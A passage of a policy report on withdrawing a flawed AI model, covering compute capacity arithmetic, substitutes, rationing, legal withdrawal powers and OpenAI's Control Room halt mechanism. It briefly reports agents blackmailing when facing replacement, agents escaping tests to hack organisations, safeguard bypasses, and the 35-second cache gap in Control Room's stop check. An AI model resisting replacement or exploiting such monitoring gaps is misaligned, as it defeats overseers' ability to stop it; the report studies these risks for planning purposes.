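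## Working out whether there is enough computing capacity

Even a substitute without the flaw can serve only as many customers as its hosts have hardware for. The calculation is simple, but companies keep most of the numbers private.

### The capacity test

Displaced demand means the requests that the withdrawn model was handling and that must now go elsewhere. Peak load is the computing that customers use at the busiest time. Utilisation is load divided by capacity, so a host with 100 servers and enough work for 70 is at 70%. Headroom, as before, is the capacity that is free at the peak or that the host can quickly free.

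Let D be the displaced requests per second at the peak, c the computing that the substitute needs for each request, and H the headroom. The substitute can serve everyone only if

D × c ≤ H

A host with peak load L and utilisation u has a capacity of L/u, so before it frees anything

H = L/u − L

Suppose customers use 100 units of computing at the peak. One developer supplies 40 of them and goes offline, hardware included. Its rivals supply the other 60 at 70% utilisation, so they have 85.7 units of capacity and 25.7 to spare. If a displaced request needs as much computing on a rival's model as it did on the old one, the rivals cannot serve 14.3 of the 40 units, or 36%.

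Now suppose that the developer withdraws only the model and keeps its hardware running. The 40 units that ran the model are then free for an older version. If that version needs half as much computing per request, it takes up 20 units, and the shortage disappears without help from rivals. An older version that needed just as much computing would also fit. The suspension of Fable 5 was a withdrawal of this kind, which may help explain why the programmers Hua studied could move to Opus 4.8 so easily.

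Here is the share of displaced load that goes unserved when the whole developer is offline, for other values of utilisation and cost.

| Rivals' utilisation at the peak | Substitute costs half as much per request | Costs the same | Costs half as much again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 70% | 0% | 36% | 57% |
| 80% | 25% | 63% | 75% |
| 90% | 67% | 83% | 89% |

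If the rivals' models need as much computing power as the lost model to handle the same load, the shortage starts once the rivals' utilisation exceeds their share of the market's load, which is 60% here. Losing a developer with a tenth of the load would therefore cause no shortage as long as the others' utilisation was no more than 90%.

The table is somewhat optimistic because no host can run well at 100% utilisation. In the simplest queue model, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average response time is the job's processing time divided by 1 − u, where u is utilisation. A ten-second job then takes an average of 33 seconds at 70% utilisation and 200 seconds at 95%. Large pools of servers slow down less at the same utilisation, but they too slow down as it nears 100%. If the rivals in the example stopped accepting work at 90%, they would have only 17.1 units to spare, and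 57% of the displaced load would go unserved.

### How busy the hardware is

Frontier developers don't publish their peak utilisation, so the 70% is a guess. Most published measurements come from other operators and are of different things.

*Harvest* (2026) cites measurements showing that, over two weeks, a major cloud provider's inference cluster used an average of 43% of its accelerators' memory, and a ByteDance deployment used 42%. These figures don't show that the industry could double its load, because they are averages that include quiet hours, and a processor can be fully occupied while much of its memory is empty. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) compares eight measures of processing and warns that an accelerator can look busy while doing little useful work for the model.

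Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Valve* that average utilisation is low largely because requests arrive in bursts and operators keep hardware free for the busiest moments. Their system, from Tencent and Peking University, uses the idle hardware for work that can wait, such as processing documents, and pauses that work within a millisecond when a user's request arrives. On 8,054 accelerators in production, it raised average utilisation by 34.6% and saved the equivalent of 2,170 accelerators.

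Utilisation is a poor guide to spare capacity unless the host also reports what work the hardware is doing. A cluster that is 95% busy could free a third of its capacity almost immediately if that much of its work can wait, while one that averages 45% may have nothing to spare at its mid-afternoon peak.

Usage limits are indirect evidence of spare computing capacity, and in early 2026 they suggested that it was scarce and uneven across companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers weren't keeping up with demand. When Anthropic capped use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. OpenAI apparently had spare capacity that Anthropic lacked, although OpenAI also had an obvious reason to advertise this.

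Developers have little commercial reason to keep much spare computing capacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much computing, and signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than take that risk. A developer that kept capacity idle for emergencies would pay for it every day, while much of the benefit would go to customers of whichever rival failed.

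### Training hardware as a reserve

Developers also have hardware that they use for research and training rather than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and other research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. The balance has probably shifted towards inference since then, because Anthropic has far more business to serve. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, 12 times what it had been a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a paper by the investor Activant Capital, puts inference at about two thirds of AI computing across the industry, up from one third in 2023.

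Under either split, the rivals would have enough training hardware to fill the gap in the example. If 60% of their hardware is for training, they have 128.6 units for it, and filling the 14.3-unit gap would take 11% of those. If only a third is for training, they have 42.9 units, and filling the gap would take a third of those.

OpenAI did something like this in March 2025, when its image generator became a craze and ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was forced to do "a lot of unnatural things", according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, an article in the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha. OpenAI borrowed capacity from its researchers and delayed new features. In a withdrawal, a rival would have to delay its research for customers who might leave again a few weeks later, whereas OpenAI did this to keep its own new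 users.

Much of the research can probably stop and restart without great harm. Epoch AI found that the final training of released models took a small share of research computing at the three companies it examined. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which already leave hardware idle between runs.

But some of this reserve may already be in use at peak hours. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around those hours. If that means its training hardware serves customers then, a planner who counted it as a reserve would count it twice.

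### Renting more

Most of the world's AI hardware is neither owned nor used by this small group of developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Most of the rest was already in use for other work, so hosts would have to outbid its users or wait for them to finish.

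A developer with enough money can rent a lot of computing capacity within a few months. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's report on its stock-market filing. The company said this computing cost significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts, and it was one of two main reasons for a quarterly operating loss of $567 million. That total doesn't show how many days passed between an order and a working server, the delay that matters in an emergency.

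By late November, computing capacity had become easier to rent. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and brokers told the same outlet that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects new American limits on Chinese companies' access to chips to free more capacity in the short term. Replacement capacity would therefore have been much easier to rent after a withdrawal in December than after one in April.

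Even then, large clusters weren't available immediately. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 accelerators, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour each, for delivery in early 2027. These details come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news report reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026). Renting them all would cost a host about $6 million a day, after a wait of at least five weeks.

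It would also be getting less computing capacity than it might seem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of more than a million Nvidia H100s. An H200 counts as one H100 on this measure, so the whole cluster would have less than 5% of the capacity Anthropic had then.

Outsiders know little about how much capacity either company has. That estimate rests largely on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor's data centres. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100s, even though OpenAI has published its electricity use. Neither company reports how much of its capacity is free at the busiest hour.

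### Whether one outage has overloaded another service

If displaced users overload the first rival they try, it may fail too, and both groups of users will move on to the next one. Engineers call this a cascading failure. The worry is reasonable, but nobody appears to have demonstrated a case between AI developers.

Claude's outage on 2 March 2026 is the closest precedent for a failed model's users overwhelming a rival. Claude's website and app struggled, while the API was mostly unaffected. Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand", and Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* linked the growth in use partly to ChatGPT users trying other services. But those users were moving by choice over several weeks, not because ChatGPT had stopped working. StatusGator's *Did ChatGPT take down Claude?* found no public evidence that they had caused the outage, and noted that Claude had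 been having trouble for weeks.

The opposite theory, that Claude's users overloaded ChatGPT on 3 September, is also unproven. An earlier ChatGPT outage, which lasted more than ten hours, shows that users quickly look for a substitute. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports half a million searches for "ChatGPT Down" and, soon after, a surge in searches for alternatives. These searches are evidence that demand shifted, but not that it overloaded Claude, because searching for Claude puts no load on its servers.

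Overload inside one company is much better documented. In July 2026, a routing mistake at OpenAI sent ChatGPT's traffic to too few servers and overwhelmed them. In another incident, OpenAI reported that a rush of new sign-ups and logins had saturated a database despite extensive load testing. This could easily happen in a mass withdrawal, because many displaced users would need new accounts. A rival might then be unable to log people in even though its accelerators had spare capacity.

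Even operators can mistake a technical fault for a surge in demand. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT* describes a morning when there were too few web servers to handle requests. Engineers first blamed users' retries, but the problem went away when they fixed the automatic check that had been marking servers as unhealthy.

Showing that one developer's outage overloaded another's service would require evidence that requests to the second service rose after the first failed, and that the second then began returning errors caused by a lack of capacity. Evidence that many of the extra requests came from new or returning customers would strengthen the case. The companies have these records, but outsiders know only when the outages happened, so they can't tell whether the first caused the second, a shared supplier caused both, or the timing was a coincidence.

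### Stretching the capacity there is

A shortage of 14.3 units is 14.3% of the example's total load, and hosts can reduce load by that much in several ways. Each row below assumes that hosts use only that row's method and apply it to all customers, including the rivals' existing ones.

| Measure | How much would close the gap | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying batch work | 14.3% of the load has to be able to wait | The delayed work has to fit into quieter hours |
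| Moving requests to a smaller model | 29% of the load, if the smaller model needs half the computing | Worse answers on hard tasks |
| Shortening replies | By 18%, if writing them accounts for 80% of the cost | Less room for reasoning and detail |
| Moving training hardware to inference | 11% to 33% of the rivals' training hardware | Slower research |

In practice, hosts would combine these measures. Delaying 5% of the work and shortening the remaining replies by 10% would reduce the gap to 1.7 units.

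Batch work is the obvious work to delay first, since nobody is waiting for it, but delaying it helps only if there are quiet hours to move it into. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) modelled a site of 240 servers using traffic from Microsoft's Azure and found that average power use was 84% of the afternoon peak. If demand followed the same pattern, the average load in the example would be 84 units and the rivals' capacity would be 85.7, so the delayed work would fill nearly all the spare capacity at night. Demand probably varies more than power use, because idle servers still draw electricity, and that would leave more room.

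A second advantage of smaller models is that they may fit on leftover hardware that is too small for a frontier model. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) explains that hardware is left over because jobs rarely fit a cluster exactly.

A developer can also close a whole product. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, and reassigned its hardware to serve coding and business customers, according to Sacra's *Developers Migrating Back to OpenAI*. That closure was a permanent business decision, but a developer could suspend a similar product for a few weeks in an emergency.

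If there still isn't enough capacity, the hosts have to decide which requests to refuse. If rivals serve their existing customers first, 36% of the displaced load goes unserved. If they treat everyone alike, all customers lose 14.3% of their requests. Contracts and self-interest both favour existing customers, so a hospital that switched that morning might wait behind a long-standing customer's less urgent requests.

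A priority list would prevent this with little effect on other users. If essential users made up a tenth of the displaced load, they would need four of the rivals' 25.7 units. Identifying them would be difficult, because a host can see which account sent a request but often not what depends on the answer, and in a shortage many customers would describe their work as essential. Somebody would have to draw up the list beforehand, and it would need to cover particular applications rather than whole organisations, since a hospital also uses AI for non-essential work such as newsletters.

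Cruder limits are faster to impose. During its rush of sign-ups, OpenAI temporarily restricted access in some places to reduce the load. A provider can do this without knowing anything about its users, but it will cut off clinics along with casual users.

### What stops hardware from being moved

If the offline developer in the example also ran at 70% utilisation, it has 57.1 units of idle capacity. Its rivals would need a quarter of that, in addition to their own capacity, to serve everyone. Whether they could use it depends partly on the chips.

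Software that runs a model well on one type of chip may not run on another at all. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators, and it told investors that the software for this took years of significant investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Epoch AI thinks Trainium plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's hardware in late 2025, while OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia. If Anthropic had gone offline then, OpenAI could not have quickly started running its models on most of Anthropic's hardware. Google and Amazon would now be better placed, because Google runs Gemini on TPUs and Amazon could use idle Trainium servers to run Ergo, the open-weight model it optimised for its own chips.

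Computing capacity can be hard to combine even when the chips come from the same manufacturer. Constantin reported that SpaceX had communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link its Colossus 1 site to its other data centres.

Contracts can make suitable hardware unavailable. Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers last from one to 20 years, according to Forlini, so the company would still have a right to the hardware after its model was withdrawn and might prefer to use it for training. To use that hardware, a rival would need Anthropic's consent or a government with the power to override the contract. Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could put their own computing needs first. A developer relying on rented capacity in an emergency faces the same risk.

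A substitute model that isn't already running needs free memory as well as spare processing. Ten servers that are each 70% busy have three servers' worth of spare processing, but their memory is full of the current model's weights and its users' conversations. To start a different model, the host has to move the existing work onto seven servers and empty the other three. The seven would then have no spare capacity, so a careful host would free only one or two servers.

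The emptied servers then have to load the new model. *StickyInvoc* (2026) notes that no useful work can begin until gigabytes of weights and supporting software are in place, and describes a research cluster whose 567 accelerators were of 18 different types, each of which may start at a different speed. Loading takes much longer when many servers do it at once. Suppose each server needs a 500 GB copy and can read 10 GB a second. One server loading alone would be ready in 50 seconds. But if 1,000 servers share a storage system that delivers 100 GB a second in total, they need 83 minutes, unless servers that already have the weights pass them on to the others.

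Rivals' current models avoid this delay because their weights are already loaded in the servers' memory. In the first hour of a withdrawal, customers would compete mainly for capacity on those servers, while hosts cleared space for older versions and open-weight models.

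## Carrying out a withdrawal and bringing the model back

Somebody has to decide what to withdraw before hosts can clear space for a substitute, usually before anyone fully understands the problem. After the June order against Fable 5, Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. A plan for the first hour therefore has to work even if the first guess about the cause is wrong.

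### The first hour, day and month

This is one reasonable order of work.

| | Whoever withdraws the model | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Try to reproduce the flaw; choose what to withdraw; tell every host; stop or drain agents; notify customers | Switch the most essential uses; turn off automatic return to the old model; move staff to work that has no substitute |
| First day | Test the likely substitutes for the flaw; ration capacity if necessary; say as much about the cause as is safe | Move everything else; search for forgotten connections; check samples of the substitute's answers |
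| First month | Repair the model; have outsiders test it; decide whether to bring it back | Improve the substitute's instructions; recheck old work that the flaw may have affected; decide whether to return |

A customer can use the inventory of dependence to identify its essential uses. If the flaw doesn't make those uses dangerous, the developer can keep the withdrawn model running for a few named accounts while they move to a replacement, with a fixed date for ending their access.

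Draining an agent means giving it no new tasks but letting it finish the current one. This suits an agent halfway through paying 500 invoices when its model leaves service for commercial or legal reasons. If the agent may be dangerous, engineers should first cancel the keys that let it act on other systems, then stop it and record which invoices it paid, so that the substitute doesn't pay them again. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, some agents resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, so it is safer to cut off a suspect agent before it can read about the withdrawal.

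Customers may go on using a withdrawn model without knowing it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to check alternative model names, fallback rules and test systems as well as their main applications. It also warned that a supplier might keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer told it to stop. It recommended recording when access ended and which substitute was used. That record would help if the substitute turned out to have a flaw of its own.

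### Stopping at once or in phases

An immediate stop ends the danger soonest, while a phased one gives each customer time to get a substitute working. The first section's invented figures show when the extra time is worth having. A day with no AI loses 60, and a day with the substitute loses 10. Suppose that after an immediate stop customers need two days to switch. Over four days they lose

2 × 60 + 2 × 10 = 140

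Now suppose the developer moves customers steadily over the same four days, each one when its substitute is ready. On average, half the work is on the substitute, which costs 4 × ½ × 10 = 20, and half is still on the old model. If leaving the old model fully in service causes an expected harm of h a day, leaving half the work on it for four days adds 2h. The total is 20 + 2h, so phasing is better when h is below 60.

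If the daily chance of an accident that costs 100,000 is one in 10,000, h is 10 and the developer should phase the withdrawal. If the chance is one in 1,000, h is 100 and the developer should withdraw the model at once. Nobody will know h accurately in the first hour. Announcing a phased withdrawal could also raise h, because attackers who know a way around the safeguards would learn that they had only four days left to use it.

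A phased withdrawal makes most sense for harms that build up slowly. The people who had grown attached to GPT-4o, for instance, would probably have gained more from help with the change than from losing the model a week sooner. A developer can also combine phased and immediate withdrawal by stopping new accounts and unattended agents at once while giving hospitals a few more days.

### Diverting only the risky requests

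A filter that sends dangerous requests to another model disrupts far less work than a full withdrawal. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would divert about 201,000 requests and miss ten dangerous ones. A full withdrawal would miss none but displace about 50 times as many requests, which matters a great deal if computing capacity is short.

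Whether ten misses a day are tolerable depends on what an attacker could do with them and whether the 99% figure holds up. Anthropic's similar figure for Fable 5's new filter covered only one known technique, and attackers will try others. Anthropic set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a technique that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Blocking more of these requests improves protection but also diverts more ordinary work.

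The company distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one harmful behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. A developer can reasonably respond to a narrow bypass with a new filter. After a universal bypass, the developer may not be able to write a filter quickly enough, so a full withdrawal is safer. Filtering requests also works poorly against a model that cheats or sabotages its work, since it may do so on a harmless request.

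### Who can order a withdrawal

The developer can act fastest because it controls its own service and can ask its hosts to remove the model, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall published weights. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That arrangement suits launch planning, but an overnight emergency also requires one person on duty with the authority to stop a model.

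A cloud host can switch off a model on its own machines, as far as its contracts allow, but customers can move to any other host that offers the same model.

The US government used export controls in June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that such letters impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring the two models to any foreign person anywhere.

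This is an awkward tool for removing a dangerous model because it doesn't stop Americans from using the model in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, but a developer that could might have cut off only foreigners and left the model available to any American who wanted to misuse it.

The legal basis for this power may also be weak. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Export rules generally exempt published technology, so they would probably do little against an open-weight model.

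Secrecy is another drawback. The government doesn't publish these letters, according to Just Security, and the public saw this one only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Customers and rival developers need to know what went wrong to avoid the same flaw. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites a White House official who called the order a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The two sides apparently spent some of that time disagreeing about whether there was an emergency.

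**The European Commission** has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, it may ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

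Developers normally have a right to be heard before such a measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* traces this right to an EU product-safety regulation, which allows at least ten working days for it unless the matter is urgent. In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must find both an apparent breach of the AI Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

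Under the second condition, the Commission would have no breach on which to base an urgent order if a developer followed every rule and still discovered that its model was dangerous. Its powers also cover only the EU market. Models that were on sale there before August 2025 don't face full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, and customers might go back to some of those older models.

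The Commission doesn't yet appear to have used any of these powers to remove a model. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and hacked other organisations, the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that officials were still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

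### Nobody has to check for a substitute

Article 93 allows a withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate", and EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate. A developer could argue that a sudden withdrawal would harm hospitals more than it protected them. But neither Article 93 nor the rule on interim measures requires the Commission to check whether a substitute exists, has enough capacity or is free of the flaw.

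The American procedure has even less room for this. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The health and energy departments therefore had no guaranteed chance to say what the withdrawal would disrupt.

A duty to check for substitutes should not delay an urgent withdrawal order. The authority could keep a list of critical uses and tested substitutes, consult it in the first hour, and publish a fuller assessment within a few days. The Commission already has much of the access it would need to test substitutes, since its evaluation rules let it request access to a model's API, weights and hosting systems.

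### What European banks have to prepare

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to plan for the loss of technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. Each firm must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in house.

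Before signing a contract for such a function, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on it too heavily. The firm may still choose such a supplier, but it must weigh the benefits and costs of other solutions. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

DORA defines technology services broadly enough that a hosted language model probably counts, but a bank could comply with much of the regulation and still be unprepared for a withdrawal. Suppose it uses Claude through Amazon to review loan applications and plans to move to Claude on Google's cloud. That is a good plan for leaving Amazon, but it would fail if Anthropic withdrew Claude. The transition period wouldn't help either if a government ordered the model off the market the same day. The exit plan needs to name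 a different model as well as a different supplier.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether supervisors have raised this with banks, because supervisors normally keep inspections of individual firms confidential. In November 2025 the European supervisors published their first list of technology suppliers critical to the financial system. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Supervisors can therefore examine the cloud companies through which many banks reach these models, but the list gave them no direct oversight of the two developers.

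### How fast a developer can stop a model

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the most specific halt procedure a developer has made public. The system stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If the monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests a reply from the model, the server checks whether the job still has permission to run and refuses the request if it doesn't.

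The 35-second delay comes from a cache in the permission check. The server presumably reuses a recent approval instead of checking again for every request, so a job can continue until its last approval expires. OpenAI is trying to make jobs stop immediately.

If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it controls. In research, this wastes some time. In a service used by hospitals, the same design would turn a fault in the safety system into an outage, so the developer would need to have a tested substitute ready before adopting the design.

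The 35-second limit applies to research and is a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT. The company says its customer services are more centralised and already have their own means of taking models down. The limit also excludes the time people take to notice a problem and argue about it, which is likely to be much longer. In June, about three and a half hours passed between the order and Anthropic's public notice.

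OpenAI also promises in its policy to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary. It applies to developing a model, so it doesn't cover what would happen to customers of an existing one.

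### What developers have adopted since 2023

Much of this was only a proposal in 2023, when O'Brien and colleagues recommended in *Deployment corrections* that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams and incident plans for restricting that access, and warn customers that they might do so.

Incident plans are now normal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes how the company detects an incident, judges its severity, contains it, looks for the root cause and reports it to the authorities. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch around the clock for reports of bypasses, and that it would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed a bypass of the most severe kind. These policies resemble the 2023 proposals, although both borrow from cybersecurity, where such plans were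 already routine.

Plans for customers are less developed. The incident-response section of OpenAI's framework doesn't mention a rollback, a substitute or a test for bringing a model back. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It doesn't cover the sudden loss of a service that people depend on. OpenAI may have internal plans for this, but customers can't rely on them without seeing them.

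### A rehearsal worth running

A company can test its plan by withdrawing the model from some of its own traffic. It should run the test at a busy time, because a substitute that responds quickly on Sunday night may be slow on Monday morning. A sensible first test might last four hours and cover 5% of customers, chosen at random so that the company can compare them with everyone else.

Engineers should block every copy of the model, including those on other hosts, without warning the teams that run the applications. They should then measure how long it takes to get usable answers, how many requests fail, and how long the slowest 5% of replies take. People should grade a sample of answers from both groups without knowing which model wrote them. A smaller group should have no AI, to test the manual alternative. The company should agree in advance when to end the exercise. It should leave out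 any use where a delay could injure someone until it has tested that use on copied data.

With the usual invented figures, the drill causes little loss. Even if the 5% in the drill had no AI for all four hours, the loss would be 0.05 × (4/24) × 60 = 0.5. If the drill uncovered a problem that would have delayed a real switch by three days, fixing it would save 3 × 50 = 150 in an emergency. At a 5% annual chance of an emergency, the expected saving is 7.5 a year, which equals the loss from 15 such drills.

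Small drills miss problems that appear only at full scale. The hypothetical hospital's nurses could easily sort 10% of its messages by hand, but that would reveal little about whether they could sort all of them. Similarly, moving 5% of one company's requests to a rival model puts almost no load on the rival's servers, so only a developer or a government could test what happens when all customers switch at once.

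Developers could run such tests through planned interruptions. GitHub has switched off old features for a few hours at a time before removing them permanently, so that users who had missed the notices would discover they still depended on those features. A developer could do the same in the weeks before retiring a model and publish how many requests moved, where they went and how many failed.

In October 2026, the software company incident.io held a public session with the travel company Skyscanner on what to do when models fail. The notice for the session, *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, describes the resulting incidents as ones "nobody has a runbook for", meaning that no written instructions exist for handling them. Measured results from a planned drill would be much more useful to other companies than general advice.

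### Deciding whether to bring the model back

Whoever ordered the withdrawal should say early on what conditions would end it. At a minimum, the developer should be able to explain the cause, and outsiders should have tested the repair against the original problem and variations of it. The repaired model also has to do its ordinary work, which rules out a filter that blocks every attack by refusing most questions.

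The June case shows how unclear such conditions can be. Anthropic reported that government researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to tell what standard only the new ones met.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The same kind of document would also suit a withdrawn model's return to service. The developer would use it to describe the flaw, the repair, the evidence that the repair works, and the result that would trigger a second withdrawal.

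The model's return can be gradual. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, the government first lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of those employees may have been best able to repair the model. A future order should exempt them from the start.

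Monitoring the repaired model on a small share of live traffic can confirm that a common flaw has gone, provided that somebody can recognise the flaw when it occurs. If the flaw used to appear once in 10,000 requests, about 30,000 requests without it give 95% confidence that it has become rarer. A service with ten million requests a day that sent 1% of them to the repaired model would reach that number in just over seven hours. If the flaw used to appear once in ten million requests, the same test would take 300 days, so the developer would have to rely on deliberate attempts to provoke it.

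The European Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer has broken its commitments or given misleading information, or if the risk from the model changes significantly.

A customer whose substitute works well could reasonably leave it in place and keep the returning model as the reserve. In the invented figures, the returning model is worth 10 a day more than the substitute, so if moving back costs 200, it takes 20 days to recover the expense. By then the developer may have released something better.
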